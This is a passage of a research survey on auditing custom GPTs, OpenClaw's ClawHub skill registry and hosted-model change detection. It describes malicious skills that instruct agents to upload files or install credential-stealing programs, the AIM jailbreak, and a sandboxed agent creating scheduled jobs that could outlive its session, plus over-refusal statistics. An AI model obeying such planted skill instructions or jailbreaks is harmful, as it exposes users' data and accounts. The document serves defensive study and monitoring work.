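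- They used a different definition of a violation. Their eight include a Mickey Mouse GPT with copyright problems and a GPT that produced vulgar content, neither of which clearly fits GPTracker's scenarios.
- GPTracker's reviewers confirmed only GPTs that the judge had already flagged, so 0.27% is a minimum.

What the judge clearly did achieve was to reduce the reading. People had to check 3,166 listings instead of 755,297.

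### What the repeated visits revealed

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. By GPTracker's next collection round, on 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest removal of misused GPTs in the data. More disappeared over the following rounds, and the researchers reported the remaining 247 on 12 November.

A GPT can also disappear because its builder makes it private, and GPTracker's data does not distinguish this from removal by OpenAI. But disappearances had been steady until then, so the report to OpenAI is by far the most likely explanation for the jump. Many of these GPTs had been in the store for months, despite OpenAI's automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. OpenAI removed most of them within two weeks of receiving a list, so its main difficulty was probably finding them.

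The repeated rounds also revealed five builders who published a new misused GPT after an earlier one had disappeared. One of them created "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" on 31 May, and it was gone by about 31 July. On 3 August the same builder published "Vortex GPT". This count is also a minimum, because GPTracker identified builders by account ID and could not recognise anyone who came back with a new account.

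GPTracker collected data from the store only once every two weeks, so it would miss a GPT that appeared and vanished between visits. The store also showed only the date of the latest edit, so several edits in one fortnight would look like a single edit. Builders edited their GPTs much more often after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and new tools. GPTracker could detect that these edits had happened, but not what had changed if a builder had edited only the system prompt.

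### Checking the links

A malicious builder can evade a judge that reads descriptions by writing a harmless one, so Shen and colleagues also checked the websites that appeared in the listings, including those on the builders' profiles. They extracted 26,275 domains and visited each one to see whether it redirected to another site, which gave them 557 further destinations. They looked up all the domains and destinations on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from more than 90 security vendors, and counted a domain as malicious if at least four vendors flagged it.

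GPTracker identified 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs. Vendors had labelled 33 of the domains as phishing, 28 as malware and two as spam, and some domains had more than one label.

One builder made 21 GPTs that promised free registration and high profits, with arrows in the descriptions pointing to a link. VirusTotal rated the linked site harmless, but it redirected visitors to a phishing site. Three builders used this trick, and the researchers would have missed it if they had checked only the addresses in the listings.

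Another builder had 80 GPTs, including a coding assistant and a logo designer, that displayed a link to a site labelled as malware. Users had 139,435 interactions with the GPTs linked to this site, but the store did not show how many people clicked the link.

The link check covered every GPT in the collection without using any prompts. Its accuracy is less certain, because the four-vendor rule is another threshold and results can vary widely between scanning services. Google Safe Browsing, a similar service, flagged only three domains as malicious. A flagged domain also does not prove that the builder meant harm, since attackers sometimes take over legitimate websites.

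The researchers also scanned the addresses of 590 external APIs and found none that were malicious. This is weak evidence of safety, because an API can return harmful content from an address with a good reputation.

Su and colleagues had found no malicious redirects in their 1,000 GPTs. That is consistent with GPTracker's rate of 446 in 755,297. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one GPT with a malicious link on average, so finding such links reliably takes a much larger collection.

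### The limit on conversations

Shen and colleagues had four paid accounts, each limited by OpenAI to 40 prompts every three hours. They write that sending even one prompt to every GPT would take "approximately 4-6 years".

That estimate is consistent with using one account. An account that runs day and night can send 320 prompts a day, so it would need 4.4 years to prompt the 511,479 GPTs in the first round and 6.5 years to prompt all 755,297. Four accounts would need about 1.1 to 1.6 years.

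This is still much too slow for monitoring. A tester would need about 169 accounts to send every GPT one prompt each fortnight, and one prompt would reveal little about most GPTs.

The researchers therefore talked only to GPTs that they had confirmed as misused and that had conversation starters, so the conversations could show how known cases worked but could not uncover new ones. A GPT with a harmless description, no malicious link and harmful hidden instructions would go undetected at every stage of the study. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and attribute it to the query limit.

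The limit does not fully explain it, though. With four accounts, the researchers could have sent one prompt to each of 5,000 randomly chosen GPTs in about four days. This would have given them at least a rough estimate of how often innocent-looking GPTs misbehave, and a set of ordinary GPTs to compare with the misused ones.

System prompts were easier to obtain than the empty field suggests. Shen and colleagues got one GPT to reveal its instructions, which were to play a character who could do anything. Su and colleagues used automated prompts to extract the instructions of 920 of their 1,000 GPTs. The query limit may therefore have been a bigger obstacle than secrecy, since each attempt uses at least one prompt. But the builders with the most to hide may also protect their instructions best.

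### Later studies of the store

By 2025 the store's defences against automation had become an obstacle to data collection. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* that standard browser automation often failed or triggered a test to check that the visitor was human. They got around this with software that clicked fixed positions on a Mac's screen.

They used it to examine the 500 most popular GPTs. By their breakdown, 91 (18%) connected to outside services. They also give a figure of 109 GPTs, which seems to be the number of domains. In GPTracker's collection, fewer than 3% of ordinary GPTs had an external API. Popular GPTs are therefore a poor guide to the whole store, though they may better reflect what people use.

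GPTracker's scenarios provide little information about the data that a GPT passes to other companies. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (2026), Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues studied these data flows in 5,286 GPTs. They examined 44,102 parameters, the individual pieces of information that a GPT can send to an outside service, and found that about 35% allowed sensitive or personal data to be shared. Only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies fully disclosed this sharing.

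*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could prompt a GPT to misbehave. The researchers tried seven kinds of attack and concluded that more than 95% of custom GPTs lacked adequate protection. For example, 91% wrote a phishing email when asked to. The paper gives the number of GPTs as 14,904, but the results for each category imply that the researchers prompted only about 4,650.

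This result is compatible with GPTracker's 0.27% because the two studies measured different things. GPTracker looked for GPTs that openly offered something prohibited. A GPT that writes a phishing email on request may come from an honest builder who relied on the underlying model's safeguards. The same researchers also tested eight uncustomised OpenAI models, which were generally more secure than the GPTs but still vulnerable to some of the attacks.

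*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026), a study of medical GPTs, found a much higher rate of misuse than GPTracker did. The researchers collected 6,233 medical GPTs in January 2026 and tested a sample of 1,500. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the judge, read the listings and flagged 49.8% of these as breaking OpenAI's policies. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of subject and rules, because GPTracker excluded health advice. OpenAI's policy on medical advice was also vague, so the researchers had to write their own criteria. The rate for all 6,233 may be lower than 49.8%, since two-thirds of the sample came from the 1,000 most-used GPTs, which had the highest rate.

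The study also set its threshold with an algorithm rather than from human labels. The algorithm splits the scores into two groups, each gathered around its own average, and it put the boundary at 0.45. This natural break in the scores may not match the line between permitted and prohibited GPTs, so the researchers had people review a random fifth of the sample. The reviewers agreed with the judge about 90% of the time. Unlike GPTracker's labelled sample, theirs included GPTs with low scores, so it could reveal violations that the judge had missed.

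Ogundoyin and colleagues also cite the query limit, which by then was about 100 prompts every three hours. They say that testing all 6,233 GPTs would have taken more than a year. They sent each GPT five prompts, so under the limit alone, testing them all would have taken about 39 days. Other delays may explain the difference, but a query limit can be less restrictive than researchers suggest.

### The store in 2026

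OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs. *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's help pages in August as saying that personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes a plan to retire custom GPTs and move their builders to plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. For affected Enterprise customers, the plan ends GPT creation on 26 October 2026 and sets 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date.

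The models behind the GPTs have changed as well. OpenAI scheduled the removal of GPT-4o from the last custom GPTs for 3 April 2026. GPTracker's conversations from 2024 therefore can't show how the same GPTs respond today, even if their listings haven't changed. Builders who meet OpenAI's conditions can also edit the GPTs they have published.

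## The ClawHub registry: scanners that disagree about agent skills

Agent skills are easier to inspect than Alexa skills, whose code outsiders could not read, or custom GPTs, whose instructions most outsiders never saw. Anyone who downloads an agent skill gets its files. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026, has a public registry called ClawHub where people share skills for it. By June, three automated scanners had examined nearly every skill there, but they rarely flagged the same ones.

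### What a skill contains

An agent skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which gives the skill's name, a short description and instructions for a task. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found scripts in 44.1% of the ClawHub skills they collected. When a task seems to match the description, the agent loads the instructions and follows them, using whatever access to files, accounts and the command line its user has given it.

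A skill can therefore do harm without containing any code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises a data file. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". A program that searches for malicious code would find none, because the agent does the uploading.

ClawHub hosts the files itself and shows their version history, so a developer can't change them as quietly as an Alexa developer could change a back end. But a skill can make the agent download further instructions from a website, whose owner can change them at any time.

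### The ClawHavoc campaign

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. Four days later, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills. Koi, the company that had found postmark-mcp, disclosed the campaign on 1 February.

In Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent examined all 2,857 skills then on the registry. They found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, and Yomtov checked every finding himself.

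Most of these skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or YouTube summarisers. Their "Prerequisites" section had instructions to first install a helper program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A few skills contained the harmful code themselves. For example, one weather skill sent an outside address the agent's settings file, which can contain the keys to paid AI services.

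By 5 February, Antiy had counted at least 1,184 malicious packages, only four days after Koi disclosed 341 and 11 days before Koi raised its total to 824. Antiy probably counted more mainly because it searched the registry's history and included packages that ClawHub had already removed. New uploads may explain some of the gap, since one account had added 354 skills in a single day. Although Koi's total rose, it fell as a share of the registry from 11.9% to less than 8%, because ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

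Twelve accounts published all 1,184 packages, and two of them published 90%. According to Antiy, ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old. That rule delays a new attacker by a week but does not limit how much an account can upload. The attackers published many skills under the same name, each with a different random ending.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious ClawHub skills from 50 accounts, and two researchers checked each one. When Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates, 193 were left, so counts of packages overstate the variety of attacks.

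*ClawdPwned*, an audit of about the same size as Koi's, found only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 1.9%. Timing could explain much of the difference, because an audit just before the mass upload or just after the clean-up would have missed most of the campaign. The two audits may also have used different standards of proof.

### What the registry's scans can detect

OpenClaw's founder first let users report skills, and ClawHub hid any skill that three different users had reported. This depends on people looking at the skills, and most skills get little attention. By 9 February, when Underhill (2026), *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, was published, the registry had also started using VirusTotal, which GPTracker used to check links.

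OpenClaw describes the process as follows:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into an archive, together with details of its publisher and version history, and computes a fingerprint of the archive (a SHA-256 hash). Changing any part of the archive changes the fingerprint.
2. It looks up the fingerprint in VirusTotal's database and uses the existing verdict if there is one.
3. If there is none, it uploads the archive for a new scan. Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool that uses Google's Gemini language model, reads the instructions and scripts and describes what they do.
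4. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
5. It scans all active skills again every day.

A fingerprint matches only an exact copy. Since the archive includes the publisher's details, the same skill uploaded from a second account would presumably get a new fingerprint and need a new scan. VirusTotal's antivirus engines could still detect known malware among the individual files.

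The language model can also assess instructions that no antivirus engine would recognise. But in most ClawHavoc skills the malware was on another website, so the model could flag the request to install it as suspicious but could not examine the program itself.

Daily rescans help when antivirus companies learn that an old file is dangerous, but people who have already installed the skill benefit only if someone also checks their copies. Koi released a tool that compares a user's installed skills with its list of malicious ones.

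OpenClaw warned that the scans would not catch everything. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May.

Some of a skill's behaviour appears only when an agent uses it. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) ran skills in an isolated copy of OpenClaw. They gave the agent both ordinary and hostile prompts and recorded its tool calls, file changes and network traffic. They classed a skill as malicious only if the log showed a harmful action that they could trace to the skill.

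In one test, an agent using a skill for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu called its scheduling tool ten times in 29 seconds and set each job to run every minute. The jobs could have continued after the session ended. Reading the skill's files would not have revealed this behaviour. But the agent did this after a hostile exchange with the testers, so the skill may have been poorly protected rather than written by a malicious developer. Hossain and colleagues also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that may follow instructions a current one would refuse.

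They ran a skill in the sandbox only if both their AI judge and a marketplace scanner such as VirusTotal had flagged it. The test could therefore confirm suspicions but not find skills that had passed every scan.

### Disagreement across the registry

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills on ClawHub in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in July. The March figure is partly a reconstruction, because their June collection overwrote most of the earlier records. They describe the first increase as a near doubling in 91 days, although the dates they give, 20 March and 22 June, are 94 days apart. More than three-quarters of the June listings had no stars or comments from users.

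ClawHub displayed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, a static analysis tool and one based on a language model. All three had given a usable result for 61,990 of the June skills. They disagreed on 23,702 of these, or 38%. At least one scanner had flagged 24,148 skills, but all three had flagged only 446, so nearly all the skills they agreed on were ones that none of them had flagged.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, found much the same in 67,453 skills from 31 May. They work for OpenClaw's foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners they compared. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the skills and static analysis flagged 6.57%, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 48.71%.

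VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same result for 87.4% of these skills. But two scanners that flagged skills at random, at the same rates, would agree on 86.7%, because both leave most skills unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.874 − 0.867) / (1 − 0.867) ≈ 0.05

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The other two pairs of scanners also scored below 0.1.

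The scanners can disagree about a skill without either being wrong, because they assess different things. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but the registry's final verdict was "clean". Both results are reasonable, because the skill has access to sensitive data and openly uses it for the purpose it advertises.

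The final verdicts show the same difference between the scanners. They come from ClawScan, ClawHub's own AI judge, which uses the scanner results and information about the skill's origin. Of the 206 skills ClawScan classed as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%. Of the 25,504 it classed as suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. These figures can't show which scanner is more accurate, because the verdicts are automated and take the scanners' own results into account.

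To measure accuracy, Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 skills without seeing the scanner results. The reviewers discussed the cases they disagreed on and decided that 69 deserved a flag. The researchers then weighted the results to represent the 276 skills from which they had drawn the sample:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| Static analysis | 74.8% | 21.7% |
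| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% |

The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed. Agreement among the scanners therefore doesn't prove that a skill is safe, and checking only the disputed skills would miss these cases.

The rates apply only to those 276 skills. A skill was eligible only if its current files matched a copy the researchers had archived in March, so the pool excludes new or recently edited skills. They could not update the archive because the public repository behind it had become inaccessible. The reviewers flagged any clear concern that deserved a person's attention, including risks to privacy or money. VirusTotal mainly looks for malware, so it could detect all of it and still have low recall by this standard.

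### Reading a skill with its repository

Many skills outside ClawHub are part of a larger software project on GitHub. A skill that reads cloud passwords may look alarming by itself but make sense within a project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many flags would remain if an AI model also read the surrounding project.

They drew a random sample from the skills flagged by both Cisco's scanner and their own analysis using GPT-5.3, which gave them 2,887 pairs of a skill and its repository. The model compared each skill with the project's description and up to three of its files. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

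This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms. The sample contained only skills that two tools had already flagged, so the result doesn't mean that 0.52% of all skills are malicious. The sample also contained no skills from ClawHub, because they had no GitHub repository to compare them with, so the result can't show how many of ClawHub's own warnings are wrong.

An attacker could also write a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the study did not test whether the method would wrongly clear known malicious skills. Two reviewers examined 18 of the repositories and judged all of them benign, but with a sample this small, up to about 15% of the repositories could still be malicious at 95% confidence.

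The repository can also change hands. Some marketplaces only link to skills on GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have taken over. ClawHub is less exposed to this because it distributes the files itself.

### Tests against checked labels

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. They relied on the original labels for skills that other researchers had built as test cases, but reread the real skills. Three of the six detectors run on ClawHub: its own static rules, SkillSpector, and AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent AI agent that inspects a skill's files. Skill-vetter, a set of instructions that turns a coding agent into a reviewer, had done well in earlier tests, but no registry they studied used it. The ranges in the table come from running each detector with three language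 models.

| Detector | Malicious skills blocked | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | 7% | 0% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 80–88% | 7–14% |
| Skill-vetter | 92–95% | 6–31% |

The choice of language model could matter as much as the choice of detector. On one set of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 was 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another. Detectors generally did worse on real skills than on invented ones, which tend to repeat the attack patterns their designers had in mind.

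Even skill-vetter, which had the best result, would produce mostly false alarms on a real registry. With its best model, it blocked 93.0% of malicious skills and 6.3% of benign ones. In the test, 60% of the skills were malicious, so its precision (the share of blocked skills that were malicious) was 96%. ClawScan classed only 0.3% of ClawHub's skills as malicious. If that were the true base rate, 100,000 skills would include 300 malicious ones. Skill-vetter would block 279 of these and about 6,280 benign skills, so its precision would be about 4%.

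More than a third of the findings behind the detectors' false alarms concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. One detector blocked a phone-call skill because it sent an access key to the company that had issued the key, which is how such services normally identify a customer.

Across its three models, skill-vetter missed malicious skills 177 times, and in 151 of those cases it had detected the threat but dismissed it. AI-Infra-Guard did the same in 324 of its 412 misses. A person who reads the findings that a detector dismissed could therefore catch many of the skills it missed.

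### Why the published rates differ

Yang and colleagues sorted skills by their developers' intent and the harm they could do. A skill is malicious if its developer meant to compromise the user, and suspicious if the intent is unclear. A skill with legitimate intent is risky if it could still cause harm and benign if it could not. They left the risky and suspicious skills out of their test because the detectors do not separate them from malicious ones.

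Published figures often mix up two kinds of risky skill. A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, while an over-privileged skill has more access than its job requires. Neither problem is evidence of an attack, and the developer can fix the mistake or reduce the access, whereas a registry should remove a malicious skill.

Scanners and researchers draw these lines in different places, so their figures for similar skills range from most of a registry to almost none of it:

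| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang | Skills whose text matches at least one of 12 sensitive capabilities, such as running commands | 85% |
| Yang and colleagues | Skills that SkillSpector advises against installing | 46% |
| Koc and colleagues | Skills that ClawScan calls suspicious | 38% |
| Koi | Skills found malicious around 1 February | 12% |
| Koc and colleagues | Skills that ClawScan calls malicious | 0.3% |

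The top figure measures what skills could do, and many skills need that ability to be useful. The next two count over-privileged and vulnerable skills together with possible attacks. Koi counted attacks, but partway through a campaign. Holzbauer and colleagues use the labels inconsistently, describing ClawHub's flagged share of 46.8% as "malicious" in one place and "suspicious" in another.

A "malicious" verdict can cover more than attacks on the user. ClawScan gave that verdict to a skill that openly offered to get past websites' bot checks. The person who installs the skill is not the victim, so this is closer to a breach of the registry's rules than to malware.

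Running a skill does not always settle whether it is malicious either. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) narrowed 98,380 skills from public registries to 4,287 candidates and confirmed 157 of them, or 0.16% of the original set, as malicious by their behaviour. All 157 disappeared from the registries after the researchers reported them, which the study treats as independent confirmation. Yang and colleagues later reread the same 157 and judged 95 malicious, 34 benign and 28 risky or suspicious. A registry may well remove a skill that is only risky, so a removal does not prove that its developer meant harm.

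## Repeated probing of hosted models to detect unannounced changes

A hosted model runs on a company's computers and answers requests over the internet, so its users can't compare the files of two versions as they can with a skill on ClawHub. The provider may keep the model's name but retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions or compress it to save money. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what an update made worse.

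Some changes are not deliberate company decisions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the assistant on X, ran with altered standing instructions. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

An outside tester can look for such changes as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and fixed settings.
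2. Send the prompts to the model on a schedule, preferably several times each.
3. Score every reply, for example as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.
4. Test whether the scores differ from an earlier round by more than chance would explain.

Comparing totals can miss changes in how a model handles individual requests. If a new version answers ten requests that the old one refused, and refuses ten that the old one answered, the refusal rate stays the same. *RADE* (2026) proposes a measure that would catch this, the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between two versions. It is defined as D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)], where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x.

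### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered the versions under separate dates, so the updates were not secret, but users could not tell what each one had changed.

One test used 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The researchers also put each question inside AIM, a popular jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. They labelled the replies to the sensitive questions by hand. The table shows how often each model gave a direct answer:

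| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Question inside AIM | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 had clearly become more cautious. GPT-3.5's rise on plain questions is borderline, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5–10% of the time.

Other results depended heavily on the scoring. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version.

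A maths test in the paper's first version had a different flaw. It tested whether the models could recognise primes, but all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to that version, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Chen and colleagues' revised paper includes composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84% to 51%. The two results probably differ because the reply's test left out composites with small factors, which are easy to recognise.

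More broadly, the critics argued that an update can change a model's behaviour without removing an ability. This distinction matters less for security monitoring, which is concerned with what the assistant does. But a change of format can still mislead the scorer. GPT-4's average reply to the sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals, and a detector that looked for those explanations would have missed many refusals. Scoring replies only as refusals or answers also hides partial help. *RefusalBench* (2026), which used biology prompts, found that nine of 18 leading models partly complied with some requests in a way that such scoring could not detect.

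Chen and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary without an update. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of its answers to an opinion survey changed. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% came from differences between the versions.

### Model Equality Testing

Sorting replies into a few categories discards most of their content. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text itself. Its test needs two samples of replies to the same prompts, one from a reference and one from an endpoint, the address at which a company serves a model. If the model's developer has published its weights (the numbers that define it), the tester can run a reference copy. Otherwise, the tester can use replies saved earlier from the same endpoint as the reference.

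The test measures the similarity of two replies, k, by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then combines three averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average k within the reference sample) + (average k within the endpoint sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

Suppose two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint replies match at 14, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

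To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester can pool the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had deliberately compressed or whose text they had watermarked. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. They then audited 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. They used a 1% significance level, so chance is unlikely to explain more than one of these. The paper discloses that one author co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints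 all passed.

Any of the 11 endpoints may have served an altered model from the start, rather than changing over time. A pass also does not prove that an endpoint serves a faithful copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the sample.

### Checks cheap enough to run every hour

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running Model Equality Testing on one endpoint every hour would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Another project ran ordinary benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

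Their own method costs $0.14 a year. Before a model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could produce, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these log probabilities. They vary slightly even between identical requests, so the tester averages several requests before comparing two periods:

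S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

A prompt as simple as "x" can detect a change because retraining or compression usually alters the whole model. Gao and colleagues had seen the same effect when they trained a model on computer code and detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles.

In trials on deliberately altered models, a test using log probabilities scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined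 to give details, so the 37 are statistical findings without outside confirmation.

The method's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply.

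B3IT uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero a model should always choose the most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. But for some prompts, called "border inputs", two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation decide between them, so either can appear. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then one of the two tokens stops appearing.

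To find border inputs, the program sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. If a prompt has two equally likely first tokens, the probability of getting the same token three times is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The probability that it happens on all five prompts by chance is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

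In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, B3IT found eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint. But in the larger search for border inputs, the researchers left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the low cost and ease of use may not hold for the most expensive models.

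These checks can detect a change, but not whether it made the model less safe. They are most useful as a trigger for running a larger set of safety prompts. The hourly monitoring found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so a tester who waited for an alarm would run the larger set about once a year instead of every fortnight. Waiting for an alarm could miss a change to a separate safety filter, because the filter would let "x" through both before and after the change.

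### Refusals and injected instructions

Studies that track refusals have mostly compared announced releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases in two phases and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Refusal rates therefore seem to be stable in some model families but not in others, so a tester can't assume that last year's rate still holds.

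The same method could track prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an assistant reads, such as a web page. The tester would plant the same instruction in each round and count how often the assistant followed it. One round is not enough because its results can become outdated. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) tested custom GPTs between July and October 2024 and warned that OpenAI's later model updates might strengthen the defences and change the results.

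An improvement against a fixed attack may also be narrower than it looks. GPT-4's better resistance to AIM could mean that OpenAI had made the model more robust, or only that it had trained the model against a famous prompt. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), real attackers watch what fails and revise their prompts, whereas the prompts in a fixed set stay the same.

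### How many probes a round needs

Suppose 2% of a model's replies to a set of risky prompts are unsafe, and the tester wants to notice if this rises to 5%. A standard formula gives the number of probes needed in each of the two rounds being compared:

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.05, and p̄ is their average, 0.035. A two-sided test at the 5% level sets z₁ at 1.96, and 80% power sets z₂ at 0.84. So

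n = (1.96 × 0.260 + 0.84 × 0.259)² / 0.03² ≈ 590

With 590 probes per round, a rise from 2% to 5% means going from about 12 unsafe replies to about 30. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, takes about 3,800 probes per round. A set of 100 questions, like the one Chen and colleagues used, would detect the rise from 2% to 5% only about one time in five.

The formula applies only if the probes are independent. Sending 59 prompts ten times each also produces 590 replies, but they show only how the model handles those 59 prompts. Query limits, which restricted GPTracker, are usually less of a problem here because providers sell access by the token. Judging 590 replies every fortnight may cost more than collecting them, especially if people do the judging.

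### False alarms over a year

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over 26 fortnightly rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%, if the tests are independent. It is somewhat lower if the tester compares every round with the same baseline, because an unusual baseline affects all the tests together. The tester could divide the 5% by 26 and test each round at the 0.19% level, but would then need about 1,170 probes per round to keep the same power.

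A sequential test avoids this by carrying evidence forward from one round to the next. Suppose the tester already knows that the normal rate of unsafe replies is 2%. The score starts at 1. Each unsafe reply multiplies it by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each safe reply multiplies it by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.97. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then puts the chance that it ever reaches 20 at no more than 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. If the rate has been 5% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 200 replies on average. This is fewer than 590 partly because the tester knows the normal rate and doesn't have to estimate it.

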